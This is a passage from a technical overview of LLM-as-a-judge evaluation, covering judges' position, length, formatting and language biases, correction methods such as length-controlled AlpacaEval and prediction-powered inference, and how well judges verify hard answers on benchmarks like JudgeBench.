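Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. They choose the correct answer in 80 pairs, but in the other 20 they prefer a fluent answer with a factual error to a plainer, correct one. A judge that makes the same choices agrees with the raters on all 100 pairs but is right about only 80, while a judge that catches every error agrees with them on only 80. Selecting judges by agreement would therefore favour the less accurate one.

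MT-Bench's raters were better qualified than crowd workers and could see reference solutions for some questions, but their votes can still be partly predicted from the answers' surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on properties such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Without seeing the questions, the classifiers matched 67.4% of the votes that had a winner, about halfway between chance (50%) and GPT-4's 85%.

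This doesn't prove that the raters judged by appearance. The models in MT-Bench range from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and a weak model's answers may both look different and be worse. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the votes were predictable because raters largely preferred longer answers or for some other reason. Either way, matching the votes requires less understanding of the answers than a figure of 85% suggests.

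### Testing whether a judge notices a change in meaning

The same study, from August 2026, also tested judges directly. Its premise is that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the form of a text, and should change its verdict when an edit alters the quality being judged. A judge that always gives the same verdict would pass the first test but fail the second.

The quality in question was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. If the evidence supports "the method may improve performance in this basin", then writing "in all basins" widens the claim's scope, and removing "may" makes it stronger. Other edits changed only the formatting, formality or clause order.

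Models produced and screened the edits, but three human annotators decided whether the meaning had changed. They saw both sentences with the evidence and did not know which was the original. They agreed 85.2% of the time on 478 pairs. The researchers kept 246 pairs in which the edited sentence claimed more and 96 in which the meaning stayed the same. They dropped two kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence, because the annotators could not agree whether the extra words changed the claim.

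Seven judges then graded the sentences. A judge can look sensitive simply by changing its verdict often, so the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its verdict stable on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning.

| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
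| Formatting only | 2.9% |
| More formal wording | 5.3% |
| "Some" to "all", or similar | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Unsupported word such as "substantially" added | 23.5% |
| Hedge such as "may" removed | 21.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, missed 44% of the changes in meaning, and Llama 4 Scout, the least sensitive, missed 91%. All seven judges noticed more often when a claim was made broader than when it was made more certain. Removing hedges is one way a student model's answer can sound more authoritative without becoming more accurate.

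The average of 31.9% probably makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, and the edits were often only a word or two long. The annotators compared the sentences side by side, while the judges' verdicts came from grades for each sentence, and a judge with a coarse scale may notice a small change and still give the same grade. The study also covers only one quality in scientific writing. It does show that a judge's verdicts can be stable without being sensitive to small changes.

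### Separate criteria, and the case for measuring preference

One remedy is to have the judge grade each quality separately. Under the standard MT-Bench prompt, the judge gives a single overall verdict, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that a more thorough evaluation would separate qualities such as accuracy, relevance and creativity. If a student writes more clearly than its teacher but makes more mistakes, a single verdict depends on how the judge weighs clarity against accuracy. Separate grades let a developer see both differences.

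Grading each criterion separately also shows which of a judge's grades are repeatable. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models rate summaries several times under identical conditions. Two of the models rated coherence and factual accuracy fairly consistently, but all three were erratic on fluency. On MT-Bench, where the models gave only an overall verdict, the most consistent model reached the same verdict in all three runs for just 61.3% of comparisons.

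A rubric with separate criteria can still be a poor one. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 audit in which Roy and colleagues found no source of judging rubrics that was reliable, predicted people's preferences and resisted manipulation at once. A criterion called "accuracy" also doesn't give the judge the knowledge to check a fact.

Defenders of preference tests reply that preference is worth measuring for its own sake. Zheng and colleagues describe it as a direct measure of a chatbot's usefulness in open-ended conversation, which short-answer tests such as MMLU capture badly. In slides presenting *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". For a poem or a birthday speech, it is hard to see what else a test should measure.

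The reply works for claims about what users like. It is weaker when a developer uses the same votes to claim that a student knows as much or reasons as well as its teacher, because someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer. A vote for one answer over another also doesn't show whether either was good. The later votes in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* record when a user rejected both answers, although the scoring treats this as a loss. Zheng and colleagues themselves recommended using preference tests together with tests of ability, because they found that no single benchmark could determine a model's quality.

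## Answer order, length and formatting: biases and their corrections

Judges' verdicts shift with the order of the answers and with their length, formatting and language. Order should not affect the result, even in a test that aims only to measure preference. It is also the easiest of these effects to correct, because an evaluator can swap two answers without changing their text. Shortening an answer or removing its headings may change its quality, so corrections for length and formatting depend on further assumptions.

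### Answer order in 2023

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice to get pairs of very similar answers. They showed every pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

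Claude-v1's bias was partly towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first.

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT each compare Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to the Vicuna team's 80 questions, with the answers shown in both orders. The prompt told the judge not to let the order affect its judgment. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 41 questions when its answer came first and 19 when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, the bias favoured the second answer, and Vicuna won 2 questions when first and 66 when second.

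GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers on 37 of the 80 questions. When Vicuna's opponent was the weaker Alpaca, the verdict changed on only 4. Order therefore matters most when two answers are close in quality, as they should be if a claim that two models are equally good is true.

Averaging the two orders gives Vicuna 37.5% of the wins with GPT-4 as the judge and 42.5% with ChatGPT. These figures are fairly close, but ChatGPT's verdicts on 66 questions conflicted between the two orders, so they provided little information about most of the individual answers. Zheng and colleagues' stricter rule counts only wins in both orders, which would give Vicuna at most 19 wins with GPT-4 as the judge and 2 with ChatGPT. Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judgments. The bias then cancels out over many questions but still affects each verdict.

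Besides averaging, Wang and colleagues had the judge explain its reasoning before giving scores and judge each order three times. The three changes together raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human annotators from 52.7% to 62.5%. The annotators agreed with the majority 71.7% of the time on average.

### Answer order in 2026

Position bias varies widely among newer judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, where 0 means no overall preference for either position. The study defines the measure as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%, so 0.192 should mean that one position wins about 69% of the time. If Qwen called no ties, at least 38% of its verdicts would then have to change when the answers are swapped, but the study reports 18.9%. That rate fits better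 if 0.192 is the difference between the two positions' win rates, for example about 60% and 40%.

Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts. The two results are compatible because a repeat test uses the same prompt each time, while swapping the answers changes the prompt. With randomness in the output turned down, the same prompt nearly always produces the same verdict. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and have the largest possible position bias.

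A judge with a small overall position bias can still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped. Minimax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, but 18.1% of its verdicts changed with the order, nearly as many as Qwen's. Its shifts towards the first and second answers almost cancelled out, and some were probably random, since Minimax was one of the least repeatable judges. Harder questions can make order effects worse. GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on the harder JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

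A judge's position bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. But on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 cases in which the order of the summaries affected Haiku's verdict. In 794 of them Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini also mostly favoured the second summary on SummEval, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

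The layout of the prompt may explain some of these reversals. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The summaries of each article were about equally long, and the judges had to pick a winner. Depending on the judge and the layout, 24% to 53% of verdicts changed when the summaries swapped places. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came after the summaries, all four chose the second summary more often than the first, and when it came before them, three of the four chose the first more often.

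The researchers suggest that judges choose by position when they see little difference in quality. Allowing an "equal" verdict and having the judge reflect on each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between the two answer orders by 44% to 65%. This shows that the verdicts became more consistent, but not that they became more accurate, since a judge that called every pair equal would have no disagreement.

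Two similar answers are a better test of position bias than two identical ones. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always called identical answers a tie, but Claude-v1 still favoured the first of two similar answers 75% of the time. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, called position bias negligible in five current judges, with scores of at most 0.04, but used two identical answers and allowed ties.

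### Longer answers and AlpacaEval

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information. They put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five items became one of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

Length had a larger effect on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that grew out of the Alpaca project. It compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The benchmark's makers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people had similarly preferred longer answers. Developers then began to target the leaderboard.

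In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily length could change the scores. They told GPT-4 Turbo either to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible, and compared these answers with its standard ones. Its win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one.

### Predicting the win rate at equal length

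Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γ )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Each of the three terms represents one influence on the verdict:

- θₘ − θ_b is the difference in overall quality between the model and the baseline.
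- Δ is the difference in length between their answers to this question, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
- γ is the difficulty of the question for the baseline, and ψ measures how much that difficulty matters for each model.

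To get the length-controlled win rate, they set Δ to zero and average the predictions over all questions. Suppose the fit gives a quality difference of −0.4 and a φ of 1. On two of the questions, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76. One question suits the model and the other suits the baseline:

| | Quality | Length | Question | Predicted win rate | At equal length |
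|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | −0.4 | +0.76 | +0.6 | 72% | 55% |
| Second question | −0.4 | +0.76 | −0.6 | 44% | 27% |
| Average | | | | 58% | 41% |

The model seems to beat the baseline, but the formula predicts that it would lose at equal length.

The correction changed the real leaderboard substantially. These are some of the results from March 2024:

| Model | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
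|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16) | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

The correction reduced the win rate of the Snorkel model, an open model tuned on preference data, from more than twice GPT-4's to about the same. It shrank the gap between the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo from 41 points to 10. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models in common, the increase could still be chance (p = 0.07).

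The method estimates φ by checking whether a model wins more often on the questions where its answers are relatively long. This works only if the longer answers are not also better for some other reason. Dubois and colleagues showed this weakness by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The cut answers lost because they were useless, but the formula attributed the losses to length. It predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, when the actual rate was 3.7%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the prediction to 12.2%.

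An evaluator can avoid this problem by making the lengths equal before judging. In the summary study, the longer summary at first won 74% of decided comparisons. Zarei and colleagues then had a program count the words and send each summary back to its model until its length was within 10% of the target. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. This is practical for summaries, but an evaluator who sets the length of a chatbot's answers can't measure how well the chatbot chooses their length.

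### Two conflicting results on length in 2026

*Reliability without Validity* reported in June 2026 that length bias was below 0.011 in all 21 judges and recommended that evaluators stop treating it as a main concern. A month later, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reported strong length bias in cheap judges and none in frontier ones.

The two studies measured different things. *Reliability without Validity* took MT-Bench's existing answers and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. Xu and colleagues assembled answers from true and false statements, so they knew how good each one was, and added empty, authoritative-sounding phrases to some of them regardless of quality. In a separate test with answers of equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version every time. Its correlation in *Reliability without Validity* was only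 0.010, the highest of the 21.

Soumik ran a similar test on 50 pairs of answers, in which one answer expanded on the other without adding facts. All five of his judges also appear in the June study. A score of +1 means the judge always preferred the longer answer, and −1 means it always preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Correlation in *Reliability without Validity* | Preference for the longer answer in Soumik |
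|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

A correlation between length and verdicts across existing answers cannot show whether a judge is biased. If the longer answers are usually better, a fair judge will favour them, and if they are usually worse, a biased judge may show no correlation. The June values are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, even verdicts unrelated to length would typically give correlations of 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction, and Zarei and colleagues found about 0.25 on summaries of uncontrolled length. The calculation may have combined the two answer orders in a way that cancelled the effect. The tests with equal content are better evidence, and they show that some judges still have a large length bias.

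Not all frontier judges are free of length bias. Xu and colleagues tested whether a judge's comparisons identified the five best of 30 answers. Most frontier judges found all five without correction, so elaboration did no harm on this task. Several still showed some preference for elaboration, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on only one set of answers each. Soumik's +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that a strong judge can have a clear length bias when two answers are equally good.

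GPT-4o-mini penalised obvious filler but rewarded elaboration that sounded substantial. Length bias in current judges therefore seems to be partly a preference for answers that look thorough.

### Formatting and Arena's style control

Formatting affected four of Soumik's five judges more than length did, with Llama 3.3 70B the exception. He gave each judge pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Without ties, a score of +0.76 corresponds to choosing markdown 88% of the time.

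On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Some preference for markdown may be reasonable, since it can make an answer easier to read. The sample is small, but the difference matters for student models. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student model learned by imitation to use lists almost exactly when ChatGPT did. A judge that strongly prefers markdown would reward that even if the content were no better.

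Human votes also reflect formatting. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to explain why Arena's voters ranked GPT-4o-mini so high and Claude so low. They added terms for differences in length and markdown to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each model's strength with style held equal, and the ranking changed. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Arena cautions that these analyses are observational, so a positive tone might accompany better answers rather than cause the votes.

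Benchmarks that aim to reproduce Arena's ranking can also reproduce its voters' tastes. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, which selects difficult prompts from crowdsourced data and uses a model as the judge. It reached 98.6% agreement with Arena's rankings for $20 per evaluation. High agreement does not show that the judge's verdicts are unaffected by style. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Answers with no content have also won benchmarks that use model judges.

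### Answers in different languages

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers in English. Seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect option on multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The prompt told them to ignore the language of the answers.

The researchers used one version with the correct option in English and the incorrect one in another language, and a second version with the languages swapped. If a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct option is in English and 70% when it is in Swahili, the 20-point difference measures its preference for English. Because the researchers knew which option was correct, they could separate this preference from the judge's ability to answer the question.

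Most judges favoured the English option when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied more. Aya-Expanse-32B still nearly always favoured the English option, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, nearly always favoured the one in the other language. Judges also performed worse when both options were in the same less common language. On average, they were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges' accuracy was close to chance.

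One possible cause is that judges prefer predictable text, and models predict English more easily than Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tended to favour an answer less the more surprising it was, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.3 to −0.4. Adding the language to their statistical model explained more of the verdicts, especially for Yoruba, so predictability is not the whole cause.

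### Why more comparisons cannot separate quality from style

Xu and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any attempt to remove length or formatting bias using the judge's comparisons alone. They start from the Bradley–Terry model and add a term for presentation:

log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + c(x_A − x_B)

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if it is elaborated and 0 if it is plain, and c is the judge's taste for elaboration. Suppose answer A is plain, B and C are elaborated, and the judge compares them thousands of times. Three different explanations fit the results equally well:

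| Judge's taste (c) | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | A and B tie |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | A |

Under all three rows, B beats A 73% of the time, A beats C 62% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. The predictions stay the same if c rises by any amount and the quality of every elaborated answer falls by the same amount. More comparisons make the percentages more precise but cannot show which row is true. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the researchers found no information about c, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

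Statistical software will still produce an estimate if the researcher adds an assumption, usually that elaborated and plain answers are equally good on average. This was true of the answers Xu and colleagues constructed, and the correction raised the share of the best answers that five cheap judges found by between 0.20 and 0.32. On SummEval, where people had rated longer summaries higher, the same correction reduced the share found from 0.52 to 0.43.

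An evaluator can get the missing information by comparing a plain and an elaborated version of the same content. The quality terms then cancel, and the result depends only on c. In the example, if the elaborated version beats the plain one 73% of the time, c is 1 and the second row is correct. Order bias is easier to measure for the same reason, since swapping two answers changes their positions but not their quality.

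Another solution is to check a correction against trusted labels. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected ranking matched a small set of these labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking did. With ten or more labelled pairs, they never applied a harmful correction in their tests, but with 40 they applied a helpful one only 59% of the time.

AlpacaEval's length control and Arena's style control avoid the limit by estimating one overall quality for each model instead of a separate quality for each answer. This allows them to compare a model's longer answers with its shorter ones, but the comparison is valid only if the difference in length doesn't reflect a difference in quality, which was not the case for GPT-4's truncated answers.

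### Nine mitigation methods compared

In April 2026, Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias across the same five judges. One was to swap the order of the answers and record a tie if the two verdicts differed. Another was to have the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict. The combined method used both, along with a scoring rubric. The table shows agreement with human labels on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

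| Judge | MT-Bench, basic prompt | MT-Bench, swap | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, basic prompt | LLMBar, swap | LLMBar, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
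| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |

No method was best in every case. The combined method gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest agreement on MT-Bench at about $0.001 per comparison, a fifteenth of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method. It made no clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

Swapping lowered every judge's score on LLMBar, largely because every pair has a correct answer and a tie therefore counts as an error. If a judge's verdict changes on 20 of 100 pairs when the answers are swapped, a single run will get about 10 of them right, but the swap rule records all 20 as ties. Better prompts reduce this loss by making the verdict change less often. On MT-Bench, Claude called 32.8% of comparisons ties with swapping alone and 12.5% with the combined method.

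Methods that raised a judge's agreement with people did not always reduce its bias. The combined method raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning lowered that preference to 0.49. None of the methods consistently reduced length bias across the judges.

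## Judging answers that are hard to check

Correcting for order, length and formatting doesn't help if the judge can't tell which answer is right. In a 2023 mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 solved the problem first, and to 3 when it was given a solution it had written separately. The answers came from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, much weaker models than the judge.

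### How a judge is misled on problems it can solve

GPT-4 made some of these errors on problems that it solved correctly when it saw only the question. The likely cause is that a language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so a faulty step in the solution it is grading makes the same step more probable in its own working. Zheng and colleagues found that even when GPT-4 worked through the problem before grading, it often made exactly the same mistake as the answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had a similar weakness.

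Writing the solution in a separate conversation avoids this, because the wrong answer isn't there to copy. The drop from 14 errors to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be.

The separate solution also has to be right. MT-Bench supplies solutions written by GPT-4 for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked these solutions in *No Free Labels* and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

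### References written by people and by models

Krumdick and colleagues then measured how much a judge depends on knowing the answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with solutions, spending about an hour on each. One question is about a two-year telephone lease that costs $21,000 in three unequal payments, of which $3,000 falls in the first nine months. The correct expense for those months is $7,875, because accountants spread the cost evenly over the lease, but an answer of $3,000 could look just as professional.

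Six models answered these questions and the 40 from MT-Bench, whose solutions the researchers had corrected. Three annotators marked each answer, counting it as wrong if it contained any error. Five of the models then judged pairs of one right and one wrong answer, in both orders. Because the judges had answered the same questions, the researchers could separate those each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa (κ) between four of the judges and the annotators.

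| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
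| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Phi 4 judged answers no better than chance on questions it could not answer itself. Those questions may also be harder to judge for other reasons, but a correct reference closed most of the gap, so not knowing the answer was probably the main problem. The table also explains why GPT-4's own solutions helped it judge in 2023. A judge's own answer is a useful reference only when it is right, and a wrong one either has no effect or makes the judging worse.

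A model can write the reference answer as long as someone has checked it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges reached an overall κ of 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, a difference within the margin of error. Without a reference, κ was 0.46. When the researchers edited a mistake into the references, κ fell to 0.21, mostly because the judges marked correct answers as wrong. In a few cases, a judge identified the reference as wrong and did not follow it.

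### JudgeBench

In these pairs, the two answers came from different models, so a judge could sometimes pick the right one by recognising the better model. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) removed that clue by having GPT-4o write both answers. They took difficult questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each, and kept only the questions with both correct and incorrect responses. A program checked the responses, and a second model screened out those the program rejected only because of their format. This left 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

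Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. It scored a point if it chose the right answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview 75.4%. A later reasoning model, o3-mini, reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting.

Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, but guessing can score well below 50% under their rule. A judge that never calls a tie must be right in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score only 25%. Later results confirm that the rule lowers scores substantially. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.0% in *JudgeBench* but 67.6% in *Reliability without Validity*, which counted one verdict per pair. The second study also found that 38.0% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed with the order. Half of those verdicts are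 right in any single order, so counting one order would add 19 points to the 50.0%. The resulting 69.0% is close to the reported figure.

Longer reasoning helped judges more on some kinds of pairs than on others. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting increased its score from 69.4% to 89.8% on the reasoning pairs, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on the knowledge pairs. Longer reasoning lets a judge check a deduction by working through it again, but doesn't supply facts the judge never learned.

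By 2026, the best judges had largely solved the benchmark. In *Reliability without Validity*, judges ranged from Mixtral 8x22B, which chose the right answer in 65.6% of pairs (κ = 0.271), to Claude Opus 4.6, which chose it in 95.6% (κ = 0.875). Much smaller models now do well too, with Qwen 3.6-27B scoring at least 87% in both settings that *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares.

These scores measure how well current judges spot the mistakes of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Mistakes by a stronger model may be harder to find. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o's from 56.6% to 53.9%. Claude's large drop is partly due to the method, which selects questions that the model generating the responses answers inconsistently. A developer who uses a model to judge equally capable models faces the same difficulty.

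### Checking compared with solving

Tan and colleagues tested whether checking an answer is easier than producing one by having four of the judges solve the same questions. For three of them, the overall scores for solving and judging differed by two points or less. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 40.3% and judged 47.1% correctly. The averages hide opposite results in mathematics and coding, shown here for three of the models.

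| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

A wrong step in a calculation is often visible on the page, but a program may fail only on an unusual input. The percentages for judges and solvers are not strictly comparable, because a judge chooses between two answers and a solver has to find one. This makes the coding result more striking, since the judges did worse than the solvers even with a correct program in front of them. Better reasoning can remove the disadvantage, as when o3-mini at its highest setting chose the right program in all 42 pairs.

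### Why an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order

A judge that is usually right can still put strong models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and an evaluator uses its answers as the key. A model is then marked wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge missed. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so it disagrees with the key on 5 questions and scores 95%. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it scores only 85%, even though it is the better model.

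Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions when the models being judged correctly answer every question the judge does. Real models don't fully meet this condition. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to score ten leading models on that test, the ranking changed considerably but did not fully reverse.

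A high rate of agreement with human experts does not rule this out. If a judge agrees with experts on 85% of each model's answers, it could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so only models more than 30 points apart would be certain to be ranked correctly. Separating models 2 points apart would require more than 99% agreement, unless the evaluator knows something about how the errors are distributed. If the errors are random, a much less accurate judge is enough. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time, with random errors, and it preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

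Judges also do worst in practice on close comparisons. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that judges' correlation with human ratings was very low when the compared models had similar ability.

### Correcting the judge with a small labelled sample

An evaluator can estimate a judge's bias by having experts grade some of the same answers. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and its basic formula is

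estimate = (judge's mean on N answers) + (mean of expert score − judge score on n other answers)

Each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term estimates the judge's error and removes it from the first. The result is correct on average, however biased the judge is, as long as the evaluator draws both sets at random from the same kind of questions.

Suppose a student answers 10,000 questions and the judge marks 65% of the answers right. Experts and the judge then both grade another 400 answers. The judge marks 256 of these right and the experts mark 240, so the judge's rate is 16/400, or 4 percentage points, higher. Subtracting 4 points from 65% gives a corrected estimate of 61%.

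The error bar depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. Among the 400 answers, the judge accepted 28 wrong ones and rejected 12 right ones, so the difference was −1 or +1 in 10% of cases and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984, and the variance of the judge's scores is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The standard error is

√(0.2275/10,000 + 0.0984/400) = 0.0164

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives 61% ± 3.2 points. The experts' 400 grades alone would give 60% ± 4.8 points, and they would have had to grade about 890 answers to match the width of the corrected interval. The judge's uncorrected 65% would have an error bar of only ±0.9 points, which covers the sampling error but not the bias.

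*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. In the example, the judge accepted 95% of the right answers (228 of 240) and 17.5% of the wrong ones (28 of 160). If b is the student's true accuracy, the judge's 65% should equal 0.95b + 0.175(1 − b), which gives b = 61.3%. The paper's own method is more elaborate and lets the two rates differ between groups of answers. With either method, an evaluator can't safely reuse the corrections for a different model, because the judge may detect that model's mistakes more or less often.

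### Why the saving shrinks for stronger models

The same judge is less useful for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a second model is right on 90% of 400 labelled answers, and the judge again agrees with the experts on 90% of them, accepting 20 wrong answers and rejecting 20 right ones.

| Margin of error, in points | Student, 60% right | Stronger model, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 400 expert labels alone | ±4.8 | ±2.9 |
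| Basic correction | ±3.2 | ±3.2 |
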